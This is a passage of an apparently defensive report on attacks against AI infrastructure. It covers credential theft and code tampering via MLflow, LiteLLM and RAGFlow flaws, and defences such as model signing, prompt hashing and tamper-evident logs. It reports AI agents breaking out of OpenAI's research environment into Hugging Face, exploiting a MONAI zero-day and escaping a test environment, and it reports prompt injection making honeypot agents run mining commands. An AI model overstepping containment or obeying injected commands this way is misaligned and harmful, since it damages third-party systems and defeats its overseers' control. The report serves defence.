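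Attackers moved at least as quickly against a flaw in MLflow, the experiment tracker, in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, the security company watchTowr saw attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog two days after it was published, which also suggests that exploitation began soon after publication.

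The attackers used MLflow to reach the cloud provider's metadata service and steal credentials and other secrets. MLflow had added a protection against this type of attack in version 3.10.0, but attackers could get around it until 3.15.0. The flaw is in a model registry function that only sends notifications, and the attackers used it as a way into the cloud account. Nobody has reported that they then used the stolen credentials to replace a model.

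Some attacks begin before a fix is available. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a November attack in which AI agents used a previously unknown flaw to take full control of a server running MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that the flaw let someone without an account write files anywhere on the server. It affects every version up to 0.8.5, and Suriq recommends upgrading to 0.8.8.

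This is one of the most worrying exploited flaws for alignment, because it gives direct write access and because people use labelled images to train medical models. Judging by that access, an intruder could presumably have changed the labels, and a model trained on them would then have learned the errors.

Once inside, an attacker can also move on quickly. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes an attack on Marimo, a notebook program that data scientists use to write and run code. The intruder took eight seconds to get from the notebook to a server that controls access to the rest of the network. A flaw in a program that doesn't control any model can therefore put a model at risk.

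### Microsoft's three investigations

In August 2026 Microsoft published accounts of three intrusions into AI systems. These accounts are more informative than most because Microsoft could see what the intruders did after getting in, and because it says how confident it is in each conclusion about how they got in.

Microsoft has high confidence that an intruder got into one victim's systems through an exposed LiteLLM gateway. The intruder probably combined CVE-2026-42271, which lets a logged-in user run commands on the server, with a flaw in a web component that can remove the need to log in. They copied the gateway's keys for outside AI providers and its database password. They then used the password to copy records from the database, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, removed other criminals' mining software, and set up a way to return.

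One of the tables held the gateway's model configuration, including the addresses and keys of outside providers. That table would be an obvious target for someone who wanted a different model to answer. Microsoft reports that the intruder copied the records, but it reports no edits. The database account might not have allowed changes, though a gateway normally must write to its own tables.

Another victim was running Kestra, orchestration software that runs automated workflows. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder used CVE-2026-49869, an authentication bypass, to create a malicious workflow. The workflow ran commands on the server, looked for other programs' secrets on the same machine, and mined cryptocurrency. The intruder later ran another search and stored the output in Kestra's own database, which left fewer files for an investigator to find. Microsoft does not report any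 changes to the victim's existing workflows.

### The intruder who rewrote RAGFlow

The third case is the closest on record to an attack that alters an AI system through an ordinary flaw. It involved RAGFlow, which lets a model look up passages in an organisation's documents before it answers. An intruder first made a victim's server contact an outside address, probably to check for an SSRF flaw, and several days later was running code inside the application.

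They used this access to change RAGFlow's own program files. Whenever someone added or updated an AI provider's settings, the altered program sent them a copy of the access key, along with the provider and model names. It hid any errors this caused so that RAGFlow seemed to work normally. The change could also survive a restart, because the intruder had built it into RAGFlow's startup process.

Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw let them run code. It lists several published RAGFlow vulnerabilities as possibilities. Any link between the observed alteration of the software and a particular flaw is therefore an inference.

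The intruder's purpose was theft. Microsoft found no mining software on this server, and it does not report changes to the documents, the prompts or the model's answers. But RAGFlow prepares the text that the model reads, so someone who can modify RAGFlow could probably change that text too. The intruder had already done the hard parts of altering it covertly: they got write access to the application, changed it without breaking it, and made the change last.

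### What intruders do to decoys

Investigations like Microsoft's begin after somebody notices a problem, so they miss attacks that nobody notices. A honeypot avoids this bias because its owner records every visit and has no legitimate users whose activity could hide an attack. Three companies have published results from AI honeypots.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, Ollama and other products. Attackers installed mining software using the same LiteLLM flaw as in Microsoft's case. They also exploited CVE-2026-59822, an authentication bypass that Wiz had discovered in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools. On decoys running agents, they seem to have used prompt injection to make the agent run a command, and the successful sessions also ended with mining. Wiz didn't capture the prompts and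 inferred their content from what the agents did.

Some attackers took care to leave few traces. One deleted the mining software's files while it was still running, leaving little on the disk to find. Another hid the software in a folder that looked as if Claude Code had created it. Others read LiteLLM's master key from the program's memory, because it wasn't stored in a file.

That takes detailed knowledge of how LiteLLM works, and the master key also gives its holder an administrator's powers, so at least some attackers have both the skill and the access to alter a gateway. Wiz reports only theft, mining and reconnaissance, but it gives no totals, so we can't tell how many intruders had that skill and access.

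GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports the largest number of attacks. The company's Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days. They sent harmless messages such as "hi" in the request formats of many models, apparently to find servers that would give free access to paid models. GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was building a list of targets, because both addresses had previously been used to exploit other software.

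A smaller campaign tried to make the servers contact outside addresses, partly by abusing Ollama's function for downloading models. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible. The total of 91,403 sessions is a poor measure of how often attackers break into AI servers, because most sessions were simple questions and some of the others may not have been hostile.

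Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports early findings from decoy inference servers, gateways and agents hosted on several cloud providers in different regions. Zenity saw attackers exploit flaws within a day of publication and use exposed models to run their own work at the owner's expense. In one case, somebody connected an autonomous hacking agent to a hijacked model and aimed the agent at a live website. Attackers also tried to exploit CVE-2026-40217, one of the three LiteLLM flaws that Obsidian combined in its demonstration. Zenity has not yet said how often any of this happened.

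All three studies used decoys, which have no customers, so an attacker gains nothing by changing their answers. Someone who wanted to mislead a bank's customers would have to attack that bank's assistant, and a honeypot that imitates a generic LiteLLM server would not record that attack. Honeypots are good for measuring attacks that work equally well on any server, such as mining and key theft, but they would probably record very few altered answers even if such tampering were fairly common elsewhere.

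### The Ray campaigns

Theft and mining through these flaws go back at least to attacks on Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's lack of a login for months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers stole passwords and access keys and mined cryptocurrency. Ray's developers disputed that the missing login was a flaw (CVE-2023-48022), because they intended Ray only for closed networks.

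In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used the machines they had taken over to find and infect others. Ray's developers added an optional login at about the same time. Oligo had warned in 2024 that intruders could interfere with models during training, but attackers are not known to have done this in either campaign. Both campaigns are over, although the mining and key theft of 2026 look very similar.

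### What attackers took and what they changed

| Case | What attackers took or sought | What they changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2024 and 2025 | Credentials, computing power | Added their own jobs and mining software | Oligo |
| Ollama honeypots, 2025 to 2026 | Free access to paid models | Nothing reported | GreyNoise |
| LMDeploy honeypot, April 2026 | Cloud credentials | Nothing, but tried to disconnect part of the service | Sysdig |
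| MLflow, August 2026 | Cloud credentials and other secrets | Nothing reported | SecurityWeek |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Provider keys, database records, computing power | Added mining software and a way back in | Microsoft |
| RAGFlow, 2026 | Provider keys | The application's own code | Microsoft |
| Kestra, 2026 | Secrets, computing power | Added a malicious workflow | Microsoft |
| Honeypots for several products, 2026 | Provider keys, computing power | Added mining software | Wiz |
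| Honeypots for several products, 2026 | Free use of models | Nothing reported | Zenity Labs |

The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports that attackers were still exploiting Langflow in September, again in search of credentials.

Attackers changed most of the servers they controlled, usually by adding their own programs or jobs. The RAGFlow case is the only one in which someone changed the AI software itself, and the table lists no changes to weights, prompts, logs of model behaviour or monitors.

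### Do attackers want money, or do alterations go unnoticed?

One explanation is that these attackers want money and computing power, which they can get without altering a model. The best evidence is the LiteLLM intruder, who reached the gateway's model configuration and apparently only copied it. The attackers in Wiz's study also knew the software well. If many intruders wanted to alter AI systems, we would expect at least a few to have tried it in closely monitored cases like these.

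The other explanation is that alterations happen but nobody finds them. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy and connects to addresses that security companies recognise, and a stolen key leads to unexpected bills, but an edited prompt has none of these effects. Microsoft's investigators relied largely on records of programs starting, files changing and data leaving the network. A new sentence in a database of prompts might produce none of these signs, because the application writes to that database all the time. LeakIX reports that Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so the owner of an open server may have no record of who changed a model or when.

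At least 201 of the Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS studied had a standard system prompt that removed the model's safety rules. The owners most likely chose the prompt themselves, since "uncensored" models are popular. But a stranger could have added a model with the same prompt to any server that lacked a login, and a scan can't show which happened.

The RAGFlow case fits both explanations. The intruder wanted keys to sell or use, as the money explanation predicts. But the case also shows that attackers will quietly modify AI software when it helps them. Microsoft caught the intruder partly because they had to change program files and send the stolen keys out. An intruder who only wanted to change a model's advice would not have needed to send keys out, so there would have been one less sign to detect.

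Liu and colleagues tested AI routers for altered responses and found some, which is the strongest reason to take hidden alteration seriously. But the routers' owners may have made the changes themselves, and the malicious commands and software in the altered responses are ordinary criminal tools.

It is possible to estimate how much the lack of known cases should reassure us. Suppose that *n* alterations have taken place, and that each has the same independent chance *d* of being discovered and made public. The chance of hearing about none of them is:

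P = (1 − *d*)^*n*

The table gives the number of alterations at which this chance falls below 5%, so that hearing of none would be surprising.

| Chance of discovery and publication | Number of alterations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it is probably high for a crude change to a public chatbot, as the two changes to Grok's prompt suggest, and low for a subtle change to a company's internal tool. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that attackers rarely make crude public changes, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred subtle ones.

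The money explanation is probably right about most of the attackers in these reports, who scan the whole internet and treat an AI server much like any other computer. We can infer much less from it about a state, a rival or an insider with a particular target, who would have different motives and would not waste time on a decoy. Both explanations could easily be true of different attackers.

### What evidence would separate the two?

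The most useful evidence would come from past break-ins. Investigators could compare the victim's prompts, weights, routing and monitor settings with trusted copies, and publish the result even when they find no changes. If they checked 100 typical intrusions with write access and found no changes, the true rate of alteration in such intrusions would probably be below 3%, because at a 3% rate the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.97^100). Hugging Face's check of its public models after the July intrusion is an example, but companies rarely publish such checks.

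Researchers could also build a better decoy that looks like a real company's payment assistant, with an editable prompt and convincing simulated customers, then see whether intruders change the prompt or only take the keys. If attackers gained write access to many such decoys and all ignored the prompt, the money explanation would be much stronger. But it is difficult to fool an attacker who has researched the company, and we would still learn little about the most careful states.

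Repeated scans could test the other explanation on real servers. SentinelLABS revisited many hosts over 293 days and could read some of their system prompts. A study could look for prompts that changed between visits and ask the owners whether they made the change. If even a few said they hadn't, that would be the first direct evidence of hidden alteration. The work would be slow because owners are hard to identify. SentinelLABS couldn't even classify the networks behind nearly a fifth of the hosts.

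Criminals' own records might be the easiest evidence to collect. Police in Australia are still examining data seized from alleged members of TeamPCP. Messages about changing a victim's model, or advertisements for this service, would show that there is a market for altering models. If years of seized messages are only about keys, ransom and mining, that would support the view that money explains what organised criminals do with these flaws.

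## Which measures keep attackers out?

In all three of Microsoft's cases, the intruder started from a service exposed to the internet. Closing such services to the public is an obvious defence, but it wouldn't stop a poisoned package or someone using a colleague's password. Each measure below leaves some kinds of attack open. Low-privilege accounts only limit what an intruder can change after breaking in.

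| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A login on every interface | Missing default authentication, and strangers' use of many other flaws | Authentication bypasses, and flaws that any account holder can use |
| Management pages off the internet | Direct attacks on those pages from outside | Attacks through an employee's browser or another server on the network |
| Limits on outbound connections | Most SSRF, and much theft of data | Changes made on the server itself |
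| Separate low-privilege accounts | No flaw, but they limit what SQL injection, path traversal or remote code execution can change | Anything the program is supposed to change |
| Managed secret store | Theft of keys from settings files, for instance by path traversal | Theft of keys from a running program's memory |
| Pinned packages (fixed versions) | Newly poisoned releases | Flaws in the pinned version |
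| Safe file formats instead of pickle | Unsafe deserialization of those files | Altered weights in a safe file |
| Fast patching | Disclosed flaws of every class | Undisclosed flaws, poisoned updates and risky settings |

### Logins and closed networks

After its August case studies, Microsoft (2026) advised operators to require a login for a gateway's web pages as well as its programming interface, and to keep management pages off the internet.

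A login keeps attackers out only if it covers every function. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) reports that MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier left certain functions open to people without an account even when the operator had turned on logins, and it rates the possible loss of integrity as high. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a similar gap in the functions for running jobs, which could lead to remote code execution in some installations. A proxy that checks every request before it reaches MLflow would have covered both gaps, because it doesn't rely on MLflow's developers to protect each function.

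In May 2026, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, warned customers about BadHost, a flaw that could let attackers bypass an application's own login check. Anyscale said its separate check ran before the customer's code and was unaffected. Outsiders couldn't reach services on private networks. Anyscale still recommended upgrading, since either layer might fail.

A private network doesn't keep out requests from an employee's browser. The MLflow flaw let a malicious website use such requests to change experiments, and Ray had a similar flaw. According to Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026), a website could delete jobs or shut down services through Ray's dashboard if the browser could reach it and the operator had not enabled Ray's login. Ray 2.54.0 fixed the flaw, but enabling the login would also have blocked the attack.

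### Connections, accounts and secrets

Microsoft recommends blocking all outbound traffic by default and allowing only the addresses a service needs. The rule has to apply to the whole network connection, because a block on one program is easy to get around. The malware on the LiteLLM gateway, for example, tried three tools in turn to send out stolen data. It also signalled to its owners through DNS lookups, so Microsoft advises filtering and logging those too.

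Limits on outbound traffic do much less against changes made on the server, and some data theft could still get past them. The intruder on the Kestra server saved the collected data in Kestra's storage and could presumably have fetched it later through the same interface they used to get in.

Account permissions matter more for stopping attackers from changing data. Microsoft advises running a gateway under its own account and giving that account only the database permissions it needs. These limits would have determined whether the faulty search function in McKinsey's Lilli could write to the table of prompts. But a gateway normally has to write to some of its own tables. Where the product allows it, an operator could give the part that answers customers read-only access to the routing and filter settings, and let a separate administrative service change them.

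This separation can fail without anyone noticing. When vLLM uses Ray to spread a model across several machines, by default it copies nearly all the main server's environment settings, including any credentials stored there, to the other machines. A bank might therefore think that only its main server can write to the model store when every machine in the group can. On the Kestra server, the intruder looked for other programs' secrets through the software that runs containers (isolated packages of programs).

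A managed secret store is a service that gives keys only to approved programs. Microsoft prefers it to keeping keys in a program's environment settings, where the LiteLLM intruder found them. But the gateway still has to hold a key while using it, and some attackers in Wiz's study read LiteLLM's master key from memory. A secret store can't prevent that, though it makes stolen keys easier to replace. Microsoft also suggests giving each team its own key with a spending limit, which caps the bill from a stolen key but doesn't protect the model's answers.

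### Packages, file formats and patches

Pinning software versions protected many LiteLLM users in March 2026. PyPI's figures suggest that at least half of installations were restricted to an older version, on purpose or because other software required it, and so missed the malicious releases.

But an operator who pins a version and forgets about it will miss security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine updates, but install fixes for serious flaws as soon as someone has checked them.

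Replacing pickle with a format that holds only data prevents code from running when a program loads the file, but operators still need signing to check that the numbers in the file are the right ones. vLLM also keeps a cache folder of prepared files, which it loads without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code. A bank that stores its weights in safetensors could therefore still be attacked by anyone who can write to that folder.

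Operators can have very little time to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. Cyber Daily reports that an MLflow flaw became public on 2 August and received its CVE number on 17 August, and that attacks began within hours of that. Operators whose scanners search for CVE numbers had almost no warning, though following MLflow's own announcements might have given them two weeks. CISA gave federal bodies until 2 September to deal with the flaw, about two weeks after the attacks began.

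### A tracking server with an SSRF flaw

Suppose the bank runs a version of MLflow with this flaw on a cloud server. The corrected record in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) now limits the flaw to versions from 3.3.0 up to but not including 3.15.0, and says outsiders can use it without credentials only if the operator has not switched on MLflow's login.

The login would change one answer in the CVSS calculation from the start of this report. Requiring an ordinary account lowers that factor from 0.85 to 0.68:

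Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.110) = 8.45, which rounds up to 8.5

Requiring a login lowers the flaw's severity from critical to high, but an attacker may need only a stolen password to exploit it. The login matters even more for the registry, because without one, anyone who can reach the server can use MLflow's own functions to change the approved model, even if they can't exploit the SSRF flaw.

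Even with the login on, an attacker who has a junior analyst's password can use the flaw. The attacker can make the server contact the cloud provider's metadata service and then read the temporary credentials the service returns. These credentials carry the permissions the bank has given the server through its cloud role. If the role can write to all the bank's storage, the attacker can replace the model behind the customer assistant.

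Limits on outbound connections could stop this at the first step by preventing MLflow from contacting the metadata service or any internal system it doesn't need. But the server often gets its own credentials from the metadata service, so a complete block may break it. The request may also never pass through a firewall at the edge of the network, so the bank would have to apply the rule on the server itself and test it.

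If the limits fail, a narrow cloud role still reduces the damage. If the role covers only the storage for experiments, the attacker could read and overwrite files there, since a tracking server has to write them, but could not reach customer records or the gateway's settings.

A narrow role protects the approved model only if the model is stored separately. By default, MLflow keeps the model registry in the same database as the experiments. The bank could put approved models and their registry in a separate store, let only its release process write there, and give the tracking server read-only access. The attacker could then copy the approved model but not replace it.

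MLflow's own permissions need the same treatment. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, by default users can only read, and changing which version a label points to requires permission to update that model. An attacker with the analyst's password therefore couldn't change the label, but one with an administrator's password could, because administrators can change everything.

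| Measures in place | What the attacker can reach | Can they replace the approved model? |
|---|---|---|
| Login only, with a broad role | Everything the role can use | Yes |
| Outbound limits that work | Only the permitted addresses | Not by this route, unless a permitted service accepts commands |
| A narrow role, but shared storage | Experiment files and approved models | Yes |
| A narrow role and a read-only registry | Experiment files | No, but they may be able to change evaluation reports |

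These outcomes are inferred from the permissions. The last row shows the remaining alignment problem. If the attacker changes a failed evaluation to a pass, the bank's release process may approve the wrong model without any further action by the attacker. Evaluation results therefore need the same protection as the registry, with a separate account that can add new results but can't overwrite old ones.

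### What four products leave to the operator

The developers of vLLM, Ray, MLflow and Ollama all expect operators to provide much of the protection, but they differ on which parts.

| Product | Built-in login | What the operator must protect |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Optional key for some functions | The other functions, traffic between machines, and cache folders |
| Ray | Token, originally off by default | The network, and the code that people run on the cluster |
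| MLflow | Optional usernames and passwords | Any server open to other machines, and the first administrator's password |
| Ollama | None | Any server open to other machines |

vLLM has the most detailed guidance of the four. Traffic between its machines has neither encryption nor authentication by default, and a component it uses can accept connections from the whole network even when vLLM runs on one machine. Some risks to answers don't require a flaw at all. If two customers give the same identifier to different images, the server may answer the second customer using the first one's image. vLLM makes customers responsible for choosing identifiers that nobody else can guess.

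vLLM's access key has come to cover more functions. An earlier edition of the guide, also from vLLM, listed one protected group, and the current edition lists three. But the current edition describes one of the newly covered functions both as protected and as a way around the key, so operators should test it or block it with a proxy.

MLflow and Ollama both accept connections only from their own machine unless the operator changes a setting. MLflow has advised operators who open the server to other machines to use a proxy or a private connection instead of a public network. MLflow 3.5.0, released in 2025, added checks against malicious websites that send commands through a user's browser. These checks are on by default, but they don't work with two alternative kinds of web server that some operators use. The login is still optional, and enabling it without changing the default administrator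 password gives little protection, because MLflow publishes that password and doesn't limit login attempts.

Ray has made the biggest change. It had no built-in login until version 2.52.0 added token authentication in November 2025. The token is a secret that every machine and user of a cluster must share. Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026. Ray 2.59 turns the token on by default for single-machine clusters, although one way of starting them only prints a warning if no token exists. Ray 2.61 extends the default to every cluster and refuses to start without a token unless the operator opts out.

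### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

Before Ray changed its default, its developers and security researchers disagreed about whether the default needed fixing. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave it a severity score of 9.3. VulnCheck assigned it a CVE number on 27 November 2025 but withdrew the number within a week at MITRE's request. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the number was withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

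Ray's maintainers argue that Ray is meant to run other people's code. According to its security guide, Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and cannot distinguish an experiment from an attack. Anyone with legitimate access can therefore do everything an intruder could, and operators can limit the damage only by controlling the network or giving each group that needs isolation a separate cluster. In the maintainers' view, a login is a useful extra, but treating its absence as the flaw would encourage operators to turn on the login and neglect the network.

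OpenVINO's developers made a similar choice. Platforms can add the protections Ray leaves out. For example, Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster.

Critics answer that people don't always use software as its guide recommends. VulnCheck classes the problem as an insecure default, because anyone who could reach a cluster's management interfaces could run code on it unless the operator had taken an extra step. By then, attackers had been exploiting Ray's missing login for well over a year. The dashboard flaw of February 2026 also depended on the token being off.

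Anyscale conceded part of this in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), which described "a missing layer in Ray's security story" and said that relying on the network was not ideal for shared or cloud deployments. Anyscale's commercial service already had this kind of authentication.

The CVE decision doesn't settle the matter, because OpenCVE records two different reasons for it. The first was that there was no vulnerability. The second, added a week later, was that the new number conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, the disputed entry that already covered Ray's original lack of a login.

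The maintainers are right that the login can't replace isolation, because the token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text, and anyone who obtains it can run code on the cluster. But the critics have the better argument about defaults, because a warning in a guide protects only the operators who read and follow it, while a server that refuses to start without a token also protects those who don't. Anyscale notes one drawback of turning on the token. Before version 1.7 of KubeRay, a tool for running Ray on Kubernetes, people who did so could not retrieve their job history through its history server.

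### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

The bank mainly has to keep people out of its systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company also had to contain its models. On 18 August it described new controls for the computers on which it trains and tests them.

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also separated riskier work from the internet, aiming to stop an intruder from getting out by taking over a single program or supporting service. It removed shared services that might contain flaws and cut back permanent access rights. These changes address the route the agents took in July, when they used flaws in a shared package registry. OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its models attack these boundaries.

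OpenAI reports that the controls brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. By mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the controls work.

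In September, another agent escaped a closed test environment. That is a bad sign, but it is weak evidence about how well the finished controls work, because OpenAI had started introducing them only a few weeks earlier.

### How much do these measures help?

Good measurements are scarce. The very low authentication rate that Mysterium VPN researchers found applies only to exposed endpoints. A scan of the public internet can't count servers on private networks, which are often better protected.

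Marr's scan gives a rough idea of how much a built-in login matters. About 32% of the Ollama servers replied to a greeting sent without logging in. The share of open servers was smaller for three tools that can require a login: 8% for Langflow, 3% for Flowise and 0.2% for Open WebUI. Ollama is also popular with hobbyists, who may take less care, so the login may not account for the whole difference.

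The evidence for pinning is better than that for outbound limits and narrow permissions, because the LiteLLM attack lets us compare people who installed the same product in different ways on the same day. The argument for the other two measures relies mostly on reasoning like the tracking-server example. Microsoft could test that argument by reporting, for each intrusion it investigates, which of its recommended measures the victim had in place and how far the intruder got.

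## How can an operator tell that something has been changed?

An attacker who gets past the preventive measures may leave no obvious sign, especially after editing a prompt or a registry entry. The most exact way to find the change is to compare the files, settings and records in use with trusted copies. Operators can also check only how the system behaves, which can reveal a change anywhere in the system but rarely shows the cause.

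### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The bank can therefore check a 140-gigabyte model by comparing its hash with the one recorded when the bank approved the model.

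Comparing hashes works only if the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. An intruder with write access to the model store could replace both the model and a hash saved beside it. The operator also has to recalculate the hash from the file they are about to run. ClearML's web page didn't do this, and kept showing the original checksum after someone had replaced the file.

With a digital signature, the bank doesn't have to keep a separate trusted hash for every file. The publisher creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. A signing program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that somebody used the private key to sign this exact file. An intruder who changes the file can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

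### Following a model through OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned this idea into a standard for AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's model-signing software in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format two months later.

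Suppose the bank fine-tunes an open model for its assistant. The signing program calculates a hash for each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the signature separately, so signing doesn't change the model files.

The manifest can cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. This would expose Divyanshu's attack, which changed only the tokenizer. But it protects only the files the publisher includes. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open model sites rarely sign the whole bundle, which leaves templates and configuration files open to change.

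*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible. If the bank signs only at publication, an insider could alter the model between training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version. The guidance also recommends checking the signature after download and, ideally, again just before the server loads the model into memory.

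Software can enforce the second check. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a tool that verifies a model before the program using it starts, and keeps the program from starting if verification fails. Sigstore called the tool an early test version. It checked only the programs that an operator had labelled, so an inference server without the label could load an unverified model.

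### What a valid signature can miss

An attacker who steals the private key can sign an altered model, and every check will pass. Sigstore reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the system ties each certificate to the identity of a developer or automated process and records the certificate in a public log.

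Someone who takes over the developer's account can still sign files as the developer. The log would then contain a signature that the developer never made, but Sigstore's *Threat Model* warns that someone has to monitor the log to notice it. The document adds that a signature doesn't show that the signed file is good. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would pass the check, and finding behaviour hidden in the weights is a separate and harder problem.

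Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model signed by the same publisher. Its signature would still be valid even if the operator had withdrawn that version. To catch the substitution, the check has to require a particular version as well as a trusted signer.

An operator can't trust a check that runs on a server the attacker controls. Kliukovkin's design for automatic checks depends on the deployment instructions being trustworthy, because anyone who can rewrite them can remove the check. It also verifies the files only once, when the server starts, so it would miss changes made later by another program with access to them. It would also miss a change made only in the server's memory, because the files would stay the same.

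Signatures on the original weights also don't cover the compressed copies that many people run, because even an honest compression produces a file that the original signature doesn't match. A third party often does the compression. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. An operator could check a copy by repeating the compression and comparing the results, but none of the 198 collections came with a complete record of how to do that.

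Part of the reason is that the file format has no place to record the computer settings used. Liu and Tsai then took four collections that disclosed more than most, worked out the missing settings, and recreated seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor. Verification is possible for at least some models, and would be easier if publishers recorded more. The bank can avoid the problem by doing its own compression and signing the result.

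### Who signs, who checks, and what it costs

Publishers seem to have adopted model signing faster than operators have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports working with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. But in July 2026, Kliukovkin still described enforcement at the serving end as manual.

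*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of Sigstore's users, found that poor integration with other tools and worries about the privacy of public logs held back adoption, especially in large companies. A bank, for example, may not want to publish a record of every model it signs. OpenSSF's format also works with private logs and ordinary keys, but the bank must then run the log or protect the keys itself.

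Hashing a model adds little time if the software does it during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 gigabytes took about 37 minutes, and calculating the hash along the way added less than 0.1%. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or almost 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file again. These figures exclude the time taken to verify the signature, which doesn't depend on the size of the model.

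### Prompts and monitor settings

The same comparison works for a system prompt, but people edit prompts far more often than they replace models, so the bank has to know which changes somebody approved. It can keep every version of its prompts, filters and routing rules in a repository and require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect.

Because people can bypass review, a separate program could regularly hash the live prompt and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. This check would probably have caught the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt. It probably wouldn't have caught the February change, because reviewers reportedly missed that one and the live prompt would have matched the approved version.

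The program has to compare the text itself, not only the label that points to it. If the application fills in details such as the customer's name, the program should hash the template before that happens. Checking the text that reaches the inference server would catch an edit made in the gateway, which a check on the database would miss. A bank that rents its model can't see what reaches that server and would need the provider's help.

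Monitor settings need the same comparison, including any list of teams whose conversations the bank doesn't log. But the settings can be correct while the monitor isn't running, as OpenAI found in July. To test for this, the bank could send harmless messages at unpredictable times, written so that the monitor ought to flag them, and investigate whenever no alert arrives. This test could still miss an intruder who made the monitor ignore only one customer's conversations.

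### Append-only logs

Logs need a different kind of check because they are supposed to gain new entries while the old ones stay the same. A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that an outsider can distinguish new entries from edits to old ones without reading the whole log.

For a log with eight entries, for example, a program calculates a hash of each entry, h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left, the root hash, which changes if any entry changes.

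Suppose an auditor who already has the root wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The log server supplies the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor calculates h3 from the entry, then works up the tree, writing H for the hash function:

Root = H(H(h12, H(h3, h4)), h5678)

If the result equals the root that the auditor holds, the entry is in the log and nobody has altered it. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log with 1,000,000 entries needs at most 20 hashes:

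20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events. Their proofs were about 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain of hashes might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which is probably enough for a bank's assistant. The method is well established outside AI. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), for example, sets out a protocol for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites.

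The bank has to keep the latest root somewhere the logging service can't write to, such as an outside auditor's server. Otherwise an intruder could edit an old entry, recalculate the hashes above it and replace the stored root, and the log would still look consistent. If the auditor holds the earlier root, the intruder can't make the edited log match it. The auditor can also request a short proof that the current log still contains everything the earlier root covered.

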